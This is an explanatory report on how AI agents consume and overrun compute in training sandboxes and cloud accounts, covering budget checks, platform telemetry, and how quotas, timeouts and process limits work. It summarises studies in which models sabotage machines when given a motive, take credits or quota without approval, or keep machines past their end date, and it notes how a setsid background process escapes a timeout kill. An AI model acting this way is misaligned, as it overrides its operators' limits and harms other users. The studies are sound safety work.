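Such a program can't wait for the provider's bill for rented machines, but it can calculate the largest possible charge in advance. If a run has a $20 budget and every machine must shut down after two hours, the program sets aside $4.31 when the agent requests an m8g.12xlarge. Four requests take up $17.23, and the program refuses a fifth because the total would exceed $20. If the agent deletes a machine early, the unused money returns to its budget. Traffic and other usage-based charges need their own allowances.

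The check works only if the agent can't bypass it. Kelly points out that an agent with its own cloud credentials can contact AWS directly, so the program that checks the budget, not the agent, should hold the real key. Kelly also warns that many cost-control products count only payments for language-model calls, and such a product would have missed the DN42 machines.

A limit called a spending cap may not stop spending at the stated amount. Morales, writing for the technology site Tom's Hardware, reports that a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap was billed $18,000 after an attacker found a forgotten public key and sent 60,000 requests. An operator who relies on a provider's cap needs to know whether it blocks the next request or only reacts to charges the provider has already counted.

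Prepaid credit is a stronger limit on spending if the service stops when the balance reaches zero. It offers little protection if the provider automatically charges a card for more, or lets the balance go negative while it is still counting recent use. InfoQ recommends a separate account for each agent, which lets the operator impose strict rules without disrupting other work. The operator can close the account when the job ends, but normally still owes whatever the agent spent.

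Automatic expiry removes machines that would otherwise keep running after they are no longer needed. The operator gives everything an agent creates a deletion time, and a separate program removes whatever is overdue. The DN42 agent's key was due to expire in about a week, but key expiry is not a substitute for deletion times, because the machines created with the key keep running and the agent can no longer shut them down. Much of this work needs machines only briefly anyway. EconoTimes' *AWS Frames Cloud Infrastructure Around Short-Lived AI Agent Workloads* describes how AWS now presents agents as customers that create resources for one job and then discard them.

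Quotas and expiry together cap total spending. If a run lasts one hour and every machine is deleted within two hours of its creation, all the machines are gone within three hours of the run's start. With a quota of 16 virtual processors, the machines can cost at most $2.15 per run, or about $2,150 for 1,000 runs with separate quotas. A shared quota would be cheaper, but a few wasteful rollouts could then use it up and make well-behaved ones fail.

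### Simulated clouds in training

Training makes several of these problems worse. The model explores more widely than a finished product should, in thousands of runs that nobody is watching. Volunteers complained to the DN42 operator within hours, but a sandbox has no outside users who would complain. However, the designer of a training task can choose which parts of it are real, and can use a simulated cloud account.

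A simulated cloud is a program that accepts the same requests as a real one and returns responses in the same format. When the agent requests a machine, the program checks the request, generates an ID and records the machine as running. If the agent then lists its machines, the new one appears. There is no charge because no hardware has started. Software developers have long tested their code this way, for example with Moto, an open-source library that imitates many AWS services.

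The harness can direct the agent's ordinary `aws` commands to the simulator, so the agent uses the same tools as it would at work. The sandbox should hold only invented credentials and have no route to the real service, since an agent that can edit its settings could otherwise point the commands back at Amazon. Before the platform deletes the simulator's records at the end of the rollout, the trainer can read them to count exactly what the agent left running. Deleting the records also removes any machines the agent forgot to shut down.

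This is enough for a task such as writing a template that sets up a website's servers correctly, but not for one where the agent has to use the machines it rents, because an invented machine can't compile a program or train a neural network. For those tasks, the designer can connect each invented machine to a small container, which brings back some of the cost, or use a real account with a tight quota. A simulator may also leave out things that make real clouds difficult, such as slow starts, partial failures and refusals when a quota is full. An agent that has only seen requests succeed at once hasn't learned to check whether a deployment that seems to have failed is in fact running, which may be the check the DN42 agent needed.

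An agent that is never charged real prices during training could also learn to treat resources as free. A reward based only on results doesn't penalise waste, so training could favour starting fifty machines where two would nearly always be enough. The agent may keep doing this when it moves to an account that charges a real credit card.

This is conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt parts of it. Language models have read a great deal about cloud prices before reinforcement learning begins, and training in a simulator need not erase that knowledge. More importantly, using a real account would not teach an agent to spend less either, because the company gets the bill a day later, the agent never sees it, and the reward is the same. To learn from the cost, the agent must see it or have it affect the reward, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than in a real cloud. A simulator can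 multiply each simulated machine's running time by the list price, show the agent the current total at every step, and refuse the next request when the money runs out.

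## What the platforms that host training runs have measured

Agents in training mostly use processor time and memory on machines that the company already has, while a cloud bill covers only what they rent. The best measurements of that use come from the platforms that run the sandboxes. DeepSeek and Amazon have each published production figures covering millions of sandboxes. These figures come from observing normal operation, so they are better evidence of how much agents use than of why they use it.

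### Millions of mostly idle sandboxes

One DeepSeek cluster has about 160 machines, with 30,000 processor cores and 250 TB of memory in total. Huang and colleagues report that it serves about three million sandboxes on a typical day, with up to 380,000 running at once. These sandboxes are used for training, evaluation and other work. Amazon's figures cover only training. Yan and colleagues counted 3.13 million sandboxes between 3 and 17 October 2026, in 122 runs that trained a model to repair bugs.

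| Measurement | Source | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average processor use | Huang and colleagues | One week in early 2026 | About 90% of sandboxes used at most 5% of what they requested |
| Lifetime | Huang and colleagues | 30,000 containers and 10,000 small virtual machines, one week in early 2026 | Medians of 17.4 and 15.5 minutes; the longest 1% lasted over three hours |
| Time spent waiting for the model | Yan and colleagues | Sampled rollouts from two of four groups of runs | 74–91% of a sandbox's lifetime |
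| Average processor and memory use | Yan and colleagues | 198 sandboxes over 14 days | 10.5% of requested processor time and 1.9% of requested memory |

A sandbox that requests four cores and averages 5% utilization uses a fifth of one core. Utilization is this low mostly because the sandbox spends time waiting, and also because many commands finish almost at once.

Runaway consumption might show up among the longest-lived sandboxes. If 1% of DeepSeek's three million daily sandboxes last over three hours, 30,000 a day do. Some may contain an endless loop or a forgotten server, but others may just be running a long task. DeepSeek also interrupts training jobs when it needs their GPUs for something else, and keeps the sandboxes so that the rollouts can resume later. The published lifetimes don't distinguish runaway processes from long tasks or interrupted jobs.

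Averages also hide short peaks. Zheng and colleagues measured ordinary coding agents, not agents in training, and found that bursts of memory use lasted one or two seconds. In the most extreme task, the sandbox averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB. A runaway program that hits a limit and stops within seconds would also barely change the average.

### Why a few heavy rollouts can slow the rest

DeepSeek overcommits its machines, but Amazon reserves all the resources each sandbox requests. Amazon's standard sandbox has two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory. One type of machine in its cluster has 96 virtual processors but only enough memory for 21 of these sandboxes.

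DeepSeek's machines have about 188 cores each on average, and an example request in its documentation is for four cores. If all 3,200 containers on one of its fullest machines requested four, their allocations would total 12,800 cores, and 47 containers, or 1.5% of them, could occupy the whole machine by using their full allocations. Ordinary bursts of use are short and seldom coincide, but a runaway program stays busy until something stops it. Several runaway programs may also start together, since a trainer gives the same task to several copies of the same model.

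Huang and colleagues measured how much a program slows down when it shares a machine with other work, using a separate ten-machine cluster. Each step of a chess program took 45.2% longer when other work used half of the machine's capacity. Scheduling controls that gave the chess program priority reduced the slowdown to 17.3%. The other work was not runaway, but an endless loop would compete for the same processors. If another agent's process caused a 45.2% slowdown, a command that normally takes 45 seconds would take 65 and fail under a harness limit of 60 seconds.

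Crowding can have an even larger effect during training. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to repair bugs in a lightweight sandbox that doesn't use containers. The average rollout took 236 seconds with 128 sandboxes on one machine and 551 seconds with 256. When they spread the 256 over two machines, the average was 259 seconds. Rollouts in containers slowed less with crowding, from 361 to 431 seconds. These averages cover only the first five training steps, and the extra load came only from running more rollouts.

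*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a platform that put sandboxes with the same image on the same machine. This removed the delays in creating sandboxes for a training job with 4,000 of them. When the platform generated training data, however, this placement rule concentrated all the heavy sandboxes on a few machines.

Reserving all resources in full avoids much of this competition and may cost less than it seems. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs in their training runs. For an operator with similar costs, doubling sandbox spending would add at most 4% of its GPU bill. GPUs left idle by sandbox problems are the greater expense.

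### Sandboxes with no agent in them

The largest surplus of unused sandboxes that Amazon measured came from its own software during a stress test. The training job created 13,516 sandboxes for rollouts, and its software deleted 7,612 of them. The other 5,904 stayed until the job shut down and Kubernetes, the system that manages the cluster, removed them. Agents may still have been using up to 1,723 of these, so at least 4,181 were surplus.

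Abandoned sandboxes accumulated because the trainer cancelled requests that timed out and sent new ones while the cluster was still preparing the first sandboxes. In the version that Amazon tested, cancelling a request also stopped the code that should have deleted its sandbox. Each abandoned sandbox takes up room, so later requests may become slower and more likely to time out.

Lost or misleading messages can have the same result. The cluster may create a sandbox but return an error, so the trainer treats the sandbox as never created. A request to delete a sandbox may also fail without the trainer detecting it. Amazon has since changed its software to keep track of sandboxes after a cancellation.

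An empty sandbox on Amazon's platform runs no commands but still reserves all the resources it requested. At the standard size, 4,181 of them would reserve 8,362 virtual processors and fill about 200 machines of the type that holds 21 sandboxes. The job also had 528 GPUs allocated for about two and a half hours while its failure rate was 72.3%. Yan and colleagues estimate that this lost at most 974 to 1,347 GPU-hours, depending on the method of calculation, or about $20,000 to $27,000 at the list price they use.

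Some sandboxes are idle on purpose. Amazon tried preparing them in advance so that grading could start sooner. Across three pairs of training runs, this cut the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but multiplied the total reserved processor time by 2.46. The experiment did not establish that training became faster once it was under way. In another run, 450 of the 891 prepared sandboxes were never used. A monitor that tracked only reserved processor time would count all of this as consumption by the training job, though no agent caused it.

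### How a nearly full disk disrupted KAT-Coder's training

Platform faults can also affect what a model learns. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes early training runs of a coding model in which the reward rose slowly and training sometimes collapsed. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. It then audited a sample of rollouts and found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. The report does not give the sample size or explain how the team decided which failures the sandbox had caused.

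One cause of invalid rollouts was a lack of disk space. Training needed many large images at once, and at busy times they filled the sandbox machines' disks to about 95%. The platform then deleted old files almost continuously, which slowed the machines so much that some sandboxes timed out while starting or running commands. These timeouts invalidated about 6–7% of all rollouts. The team changed the platform to delete images earlier if training was unlikely to need them again soon. Disk use fell to about 60%, and invalid rollouts from timeouts fell below 1%.

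A timeout like this can produce a false reward if the trainer scores the attempt as zero, because the agent may have written a correct repair that the slow disk kept it from submitting. Discarding the attempt wastes the computing time but avoids training the agent on a false reward. The KwaiKAT team calls these rollouts invalid but doesn't say how its trainer scored them.

A separate bug caused the clearest false rewards in the report. Settings the platform applied when starting a sandbox could override those the grader needed. The grader then gave wrong results on another 6–7% of samples, in effect reversing passes and failures. A third fault put the sandbox's replies out of step with the agent's commands, and in the worst cases the agent received about 40 empty replies in a row. After the team fixed most of these problems, the overall sandbox error rate fell from about 16% to below 2%,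 and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

An error rate of 16% would be especially harmful to a trainer that compares attempts within a group. If failures were independent, 75% of groups of eight would contain at least one affected attempt, and 15% would even at an error rate of 2%. Real failures tend to cluster on particular machines, so they would reach fewer groups, but some groups would have several affected attempts. KAT-Coder's trainer does not compare attempts within a group, so these percentages do not describe its runs.

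Images filled the disks in this case, but thousands of agents installing packages could fill them too. Either way, the timeouts would affect any rollouts on the machine, including those that had installed nothing.

### The missing rate of agent-caused failures

No training platform appears to have published how often agents cause timeouts, run out of memory or reach a process limit. The available counts either measure something similar or combine several causes.

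Yuan and colleagues come closest to measuring runaway use, with a count of commands that ran past a 60-second limit. Agents in containers averaged between 0.83 and 0.93 of these timeouts per rollout, compared with 0.31 to 0.39 for agents in the lighter sandbox. Each training run covered 1,600 tasks with eight rollouts per task, so agents in containers would have had more than 10,000 timeouts per run. Each timeout used up a fifth of the 300 seconds that an agent had for the whole rollout.

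One of the models averaged 0.83 timeouts when trained in containers and 0.34 in the lighter sandbox. Both runs started with the same model and used tasks from the same set, so a large part of the difference probably comes from the sandbox rather than the agent's choices. However, the two copies of the model may have diverged during training, and even the 0.34 timeouts in the lighter sandbox could include slow tests as well as endless commands.

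Training can also raise the number of timeouts by making agents work for longer. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents trained other agents, and the trained models tended to take more steps per task. On a set of development tasks with a 600-second limit, the untrained model never timed out, while most trained versions timed out between 4 and 22 times. These timeouts occurred when the trained models were tested, not during training. Longer attempts may also be more thorough, so the increase is not necessarily waste.

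In one group of runs in Amazon's logs, 453,155 attempts to start an agent session produced 40,039 sandbox failures. Nearly all of these occurred because the cluster could not create the sandbox. Only one was an eviction, in which the cluster removes a sandbox, often because it has used too much memory or disk. These figures do not give a rate of excessive memory or disk use. If a program inside a sandbox uses too much memory, the kernel can kill that program and leave the sandbox running, and a log of sandbox failures would not normally record this.

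Other companies list failures in categories too broad to show which ones agents caused. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) attributes 36% of software failures in its reinforcement learning to sandboxes and tool calls, and 56% to the software that generates the model's text. An agent's endless command and a crashed sandbox could both fall in the 36%. The percentages are also shares of all failures, so they don't show how many rollouts failed.

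*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) lists what interrupted the training of two models, including faulty GPU memory, a grader that the trainer could not reach over the network, and a Kubernetes failure that crashed the machines' containers for cybersecurity tasks. The paper attributes none of them to an agent's command. But the list would leave out most runaway consumption, because an agent that ruins only its own sandbox doesn't interrupt a whole training run.

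### Counting consumption and assigning blame

Telemetry, the automatic record of what machines are doing, can show that a sandbox used four cores for an hour, but calling that waste requires knowing what the task needed. Zheng and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same test command took up 7.4% of execution time with one model and 20.5% with another. Some of those runs may have checked a new change to the code, while others may have repeated a test that was certain to fail again.

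Blame is even harder to assign because platforms label failures by where they appear. *K2-Horizon* describes sandboxes that Kubernetes destroyed for exceeding their requested memory or disk space, and classes these failures as infrastructure errors. The agent may have installed far more than it needed, or the operator may have requested too little for a reasonable task. Both cases leave the same eviction record, but the agent should learn to avoid only the first.

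Reading the whole trajectory helps, but does not always show why an attempt failed. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), an evaluation of agents on very long software tasks, used a language model to examine 746 failed attempts. In 141 of them, the harness or sandbox had failed before the agent did anything. Another 79 had too little evidence to classify. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench results, infrastructure errors made up about 27% of all attempts. The analysis counted timeouts as results of the agent's own work, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed because the agent had already done what the task required.

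In training, the evidence is also spread over many machines. *LEGO-RL* points out that each machine records only part of what happened, and that a failure can begin in one stage and appear in another. For example, a slow disk may first show up as a late reply, then as a timeout in the harness and finally as a failed test in the trainer's log.

Yan and colleagues list 41 operational problems from Amazon's incident records and estimate the GPU time lost in ten of them. The upper limit for the total is 7,124 to 7,818 GPU-hours, and about half of that loss has no established cause. Agents' commands can set off two of the listed problems, commands that never returned and leftover processes that blocked a sandbox, but Yan and colleagues do not estimate the GPU time lost to either.

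Rerunning an agent's recorded commands on an otherwise idle machine could help separate the causes of timeouts. A command that times out again is probably the cause itself, while one that finishes quickly was more likely slowed by conditions on the original machine. Huang and colleagues already replay recorded commands to compare sandbox setups. Doing the same with a random sample of failed rollouts could produce the first estimate of how often agents in training cause their own timeouts.

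## Experiments on whether models overload machines deliberately

Replaying an agent's commands can show which process overloaded a machine, but not whether the model was trying to acquire the machine's resources. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts that capable agents will try, because resources help with almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted".

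Omohundro also predicted that such systems would use their resources efficiently. His theory therefore doesn't predict an endless loop that computes nothing or a forgotten server, since neither benefits the agent. ROME's mining would fit the theory better, if it was deliberate.

### Why resources might attract an agent

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned a related argument into theorems. They define the power of a situation as how well a perfect agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. For a state s of the environment:

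POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the total reward that a perfect agent would collect from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total on the scale of a single reward.

Suppose the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck with one outcome, such as being switched off, has a power of 1/2. An agent that can pick the better of two outcomes and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With n outcomes to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1), so the eleventh option adds less than 0.01. Losing even a small amount of reward to get that option would cancel the gain.

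The theorems apply to environments where one choice leads to a larger set of options than another, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. For any reward function that favours the smaller set, swapping rewards between matching outcomes produces one that favours the larger set. Keeping more options open is therefore optimal for at least as many of the rearranged reward functions as closing options off.

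The proof assumes that the environment is finite and that the agent can observe it fully and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained policies are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

A trainer also doesn't pick a reward function at random. In a bug-repair task the reward depends on the tests, and if the repair takes five seconds on one processor, nine more processors don't increase the reward. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states more generally that extra options can't lower the best achievable score, provided that they carry no penalty and leave the existing options unchanged. The best score may stay the same, and then the reward gives the agent no reason to take the processors or to leave them alone.

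Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that resources would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other things. He adds that counting rearranged reward functions reveals little about a particular agent, because that agent acts on the values it has. His main target is the stronger claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. An agent could ruin a training run without seeking nearly that much power, but we would still need evidence that it pursues resources because they are useful.

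Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the argument but doubts that it predicts much, because ranking an agent's options by power is often impossible without knowing its goals. The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An agent confined to a few processor cores is far from that position, so the theory is of little use in predicting its behavior.

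### Training small models with a motive to do harm

*The Missing Half* is the closest to a direct test during training. A group from Tsinghua University, the National University of Singapore and WeChat trained eight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. The models wrote Python programs for ordinary coding problems, and the reward depended on test cases. The group changed only the system prompt, the fixed text a model receives before each problem.

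The group wrote 36 prompts for each of three levels. At the first level, the prompt asks for harm outright. In one example, an intern wants a hidden endless loop that will freeze the processor, so that he can demonstrate an alert to his manager. At the second level, the prompt only hints at harm. It might tell a model facing retirement that it shares memory with its rivals, and that code using a lot of memory could affect their training. At the third level, the prompt gives background that supplies a motive but no method.

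Three of the ten kinds of harm concern resources: overloading the processor, filling the disk and exhausting memory. In the table below, the first three score columns show the average score across these three harms at each level. The last three show the score for each harm at the background level only.

| Model | Instruction | Hint | Background | Processor | Disk | Memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
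| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 | 96.3 | 81.5 | 100 | 100 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 85.2 | 59.3 | 44.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.8 | 59.3 | 40.7 | 44.4 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.5 | 55.6 | 33.3 | 0 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 77.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 88.9 | 33.3 | 55.6 | 33.3 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 66.7 | 33.3 | 11.1 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
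| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 44.4 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |

The average resource harm score across the eight models was 81 with an instruction, 53 with a hint and 39 with background alone. The models caused resource harm about twice as often as they tampered with files when given background alone, since the average for file tampering was 19.

These scores reflect how many training runs produced a harmful program, not how many programs were harmful. Each prompt had its own run of at most 20 steps, which stopped and counted as positive as soon as one harmful program appeared. With a batch size of 32, a full run includes at least 640 programs. If 1% of programs were harmful, independently of one another, 99.8% of runs would be positive. If about one in 900 were harmful, about half of runs would be positive. Llama's scores of 100 are therefore compatible with normal behavior in the great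 majority of its answers.

Each score is based on very few prompts. The reasoning models had one run per prompt, and their scores come in thirds for resource and network harms and in quarters for the six kinds of file tampering. This fits three prompts for each resource or network harm and four for each kind of tampering, which add up to exactly 36. The other models had three runs per prompt, so Llama's 44.4 for memory means four positive runs out of nine. Qwen3-8B's 33.3 in thinking mode means one out of three. With so few runs, a model with an even chance of misbehaving each time would score zero out of three one time in eight.

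The group also detected the three harms in different ways. For disks, it checked whether the relevant files or directories had changed. For processors and memory, it searched the code for suspicious operations, then asked another model, GPT-4.1, whether they were intentional. The processor check relied on comments that revealed intent, so it would have missed a program that wasted hours of computing without such comments. It also treated calls to `sleep` as suspicious, although a sleeping program uses almost no processor time. The higher scores for disks may therefore be partly due to a looser test.

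Some of the programs would certainly have caused trouble. One from Qwen2.5-Coder solved its problem and then built a list of a billion random numbers, which takes about 32 GB in standard Python. The model wrote in the program's comments that the purpose was to increase memory usage.

Even the prompts that supply only background contain some encouragement. The paper prints two of them, which concern other kinds of harm, a falsified score and a leaked plan. In one, a developer remarks that it "would be nice if someone could help", and the other suggests that "maybe you should do something" for a rival company. All the published scores come from models that had received such material, so they don't provide an estimate of how often a model would overload a machine unprompted. The researchers expect these harms to occur only sporadically under current practice.

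### When the motive is in a file

The low scores in thinking mode are less reassuring than they look, because the group found that these models mostly concentrated on the coding problem and disregarded the system prompt. The group then gave the same two models a shell and moved the prompt's text into a file, `important_msg.txt`, next to the coding problem. With background alone, the average for resource harms rose from 11.1 to 66.7 for Qwen3-4B and 61.1 for Qwen3-8B.

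This is the part of the study most like agent training, and it suggests that the earlier scores reflected inattention more than restraint. But the agents were also instructed not to miss anything important in the files and to consider everything they found. An agent repairing a real repository would have less reason to act on a stray note.

In another experiment, the group moved the motive from the prompt into 100 documents that Llama was trained on beforehand. When a tenth of the documents contained the relevant background, Llama showed no harmful behaviour. When the group rewrote the background to resemble ordinary web text and used a larger share of it, harmful behaviour reached 100% in three of four scenarios, two of which involved processor and memory overload. This makes it more plausible that an agent could pick up such behaviour from text it has read, which is one explanation of the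 ROME incident. However, the relevant text made up a far larger share of these documents than it would of normal training data.

### Sabotage is different from acquiring resources

*The Missing Half* defines its resource harms by their effect on others. The model overloads a processor to stall other processes, fills a disk so that nothing else can write to it, or exhausts memory to cause crashes. These actions give the model no extra computing power for its own work, and they slow down its own program too if it shares the machine.

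An agent that acquires resources for its own use would behave differently, for example by claiming idle GPUs to finish an experiment sooner. Omohundro's argument directly implies that agents will acquire resources, but it implies sabotage only where harming a rival serves the agent's goal. The prompt about shared memory creates such a case by telling the model that its survival may depend on disrupting the others. Llama's high scores therefore show that a small model will sometimes sabotage a machine when a prompt supplies a reason, but they are weak evidence that it would try to acquire computing power.

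A quota on each sandbox can protect other rollouts both from agents that seek more resources and from saboteurs. But an agent that seeks more resources has a reason to get around its own quota, which a saboteur may not need to do.

### Whether reinforcement learning strengthens these tendencies

*The Missing Half* observed models during training, but it stopped each run at the first harmful program, so its scores don't show whether such programs became more or less common as training went on. When the group followed one case for 60 steps, the share of harmful programs dropped quickly and settled at a low level above zero. Llama's harmful programs tended not to solve the problem, so they failed the tests and training discouraged them. A more capable model could write programs that solve the problem and also do harm, and so keep its reward.

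The share of harmful programs rose when the group added a second reward for following the system prompt. This is unsurprising, because that reward gave its highest score only to programs that included the harmful action. The harmful action in this test was leaking data, and the group did not repeat the test for resource overload.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) reports on an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, over a complete course of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The researchers gave 16 successive versions of the model the same 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as evading shutdown, deceiving people or running copies of themselves. Another model judged whether each answer showed such behaviour.

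The rate was 25.0% after training on example answers and 38.2% (29 scenarios) after training on pairs of better and worse answers. During reinforcement learning, it rose to a peak of 46.1% (35 scenarios) at step 200, then fell to 11.8% (9 scenarios) by the end. The rise is doubtful, because it amounts to six scenarios and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak. The fall is much larger, and the judges agreed on 88% of answers at the end.

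This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes such behaviour more common. However, the scenarios asked for text, and none of the six types of behaviour was specifically about hoarding resources. Alparslan and colleagues also point out that solving a maths or coding problem gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources. An agent with a shell may have more incentive, because extra processors can help it finish before a timeout.

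### Stronger agents and resources that belong to others

Two studies from 2026 let more capable agents run real commands, though not during training. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) made seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, administrators of a Linux sandbox. Each model attempted a sequence of ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 task attempts. A judge model looked for actions beyond what the task required.

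Resource acquisition averaged 0.87% and was highest for GPT-5 mini, at 3.7%. The category includes unnecessary data collection and network scanning, so the rate for processors or memory alone could be lower. These figures are not corrected for a human review that rejected 11 of the 51 cases the judge had flagged as power-seeking of any kind. When Azarm and colleagues instructed a model to seek power, the judge flagged all 40 runs, so it can detect blatant cases. The judge read commands and stated reasons, so it might not detect when an ordinary command uses ten times the memory it needs.

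A threat of termination did not make power-seeking more common. The rate was 1% with the threat alone and 2% without it. The agent sought power in 8.7% of attempts that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer, though the extra turns gave it more opportunities.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built tasks in which taking resources would help the agent. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and it can take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it can submit a GPU job through a higher-quota account that it was not assigned. Others let it disable controls about to shut down a costly training run, or keep a virtual machine running past its end date.

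Ten models attempted seven such tasks, each in eight versions, three times per version. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models took it 57 times, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The rules permitted the shortcut in some versions, so the 5.1% does not measure only disobedience.

Agents took a permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help with the task. Telling them that success was critical had no effect, but blocking the official route raised the number of cases from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. This fits the idea that agents take resources as a means to an end. They also took no more than they needed. When the budget was 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took exactly 500 from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

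An agent in training faces a similar choice when its task needs more memory or time than its sandbox allows. In a follow-up on the two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with the official route blocked, and the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. When the agents could instead complete the task by reporting that they were blocked, they took the shortcut in 4 of 18. A reminder of the policy also reduced this to 4, but the option to report gave the agents an acceptable way to finish, which they used in 14 attempts.

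## How timeouts and quotas work, and where they fail

To enforce a timeout or quota, the kernel or the harness tracks one number, such as seconds elapsed or memory in use, and intervenes when it reaches a maximum. This works the same way whether the agent is sabotaging the machine, is collecting resources, or has only left a server running. Because each limit covers only one number, a sandbox needs several limits.

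Linux applies most quotas to control groups, which are sets of processes that the kernel counts together. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes them as a tree in which groups can contain smaller groups. Every process belongs to exactly one group, and any process it starts begins in the same one. A container normally has its own group, so everything the agent starts counts towards the container's limits. A smaller group can have stricter limits than the group that contains it, but it can't exceed the outer group's limits.

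### Timeouts

The usual timeout covers one command. The harness kills the command if it is still running a set time after being sent. This stops a busy loop, and also a `cat` that is waiting for input and uses too few resources to reach a quota. The agent typically gets the output so far and exit status 124, the conventional Linux code for a timeout, and can then try something else.

A working command can also time out because the host is crowded or the limit is too short. Yan and colleagues describe grading requests that left out the time limit, so Amazon's software applied its default of 300 seconds. This cut test runs short, causing repairs known to be correct to fail. They passed again with a limit of 1,800 seconds, and a check now prevents grading from starting if the limit is missing.

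A command that times out may have done part of its work. Suppose the harness sends `echo "debug=1" >> settings.txt`, which adds a line to a file, and the reply gets lost. If the harness resends the command, the file may end up with the line twice. Amazon's software therefore sends each command only once. An earlier version of DeepSeek's training system had a similar problem when a training job resumed after an interruption. It kept a log of commands and reused the recorded results of finished commands instead of rerunning them.

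An agent that keeps repeating a short command never reaches the command timeout, so the whole rollout needs a limit too. In NVIDIA's system, the rollout clock runs while the server prepares the container, runs the agent or scores the result. Zhang and colleagues pause the clock while the rollout waits in a queue, so that delays on the server don't use up the agent's time. But the clock still runs while the agent waits for the model's next command, so a slow model server can use up that time.

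The trainer can also cancel a rollout early, for example when it already has enough valid attempts. NVIDIA's server then stops the agent's work, closes the container and responds to the trainer's pending request. In a test on eight GPUs, the system completed 0.37 rollouts per second with these cancellations and 0.30 when it waited for every rollout to finish. Some of the cancelled rollouts may have been working properly, only slowly, so the 23% gain doesn't measure how much runaway agents slow the system down.

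An idle timeout stops sandboxes that are no longer in use. In an example request given by Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek's platform stops a sandbox after 300 idle seconds. The effect depends on what counts as idle. If idle means receiving no commands, the platform will stop a sandbox with a forgotten endless loop, but also one whose model takes six minutes to write its next command. If idle means low processor use, the endless loop will keep the sandbox running.

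A platform can pause a container instead of deleting it. When DeepSeek interrupts a training job, its platform freezes the job's containers and moves much of their memory to disk. A frozen endless loop uses no processor time, but it continues from the same point when the next command resumes the container.

### How a process limit stops a fork bomb

The operator sets a process limit by writing a number to a file called `pids.max` in the control group. According to the Linux kernel documentation, new groups have no limit of their own by default. The count includes threads, which are parallel strands of work inside one process. A program with 200 threads therefore counts as 200 towards the limit, so a limit that looks generous may stop an ordinary build or test run.

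Suppose a sandbox is limited to 512 processes and contains only a shell, and the agent starts one copy of a program that doubles its number of copies every round. After eight rounds there are 256 copies, which makes 257 processes with the shell. In the ninth round, each of the 256 copies tries to duplicate itself. The first 255 attempts succeed, which brings the total to 512, and the kernel blocks the last one. Further attempts fail until a process ends.

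Other containers on the host can still start processes, because this one can't use up the shared supply of process numbers. The limit blocks new processes but doesn't kill existing ones, so the 511 copies remain in the sandbox, and any that keep trying to duplicate themselves keep the processor busy.

The agent gets a clear error, such as `fork: Resource temporarily unavailable`, whenever its shell tries to start a program, even `ls`. Bash's built-in `kill` command still works because it needs no new process, but if the agent kills one copy, another may take the freed process slot before the agent can use it. The reliable way to end a fork bomb is to kill all the copies at once.

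### Why a background job can survive a timeout

Unix has an older way of grouping processes, separate from control groups. Each process has a process-group number, which the processes it starts inherit. A harness can send one kill signal to the whole group, as Amazon's software does when a command times out.

A process can leave its group by starting a new session, which also gives it a new group number. The command `setsid` does this, and many server programs do it themselves so that they keep running after the user closes the terminal. If an agent starts such a server and the command later times out, the kill signal goes to the old group number and misses the server. A child process survived the group kill this way in one of the eight scenarios Amazon tested.

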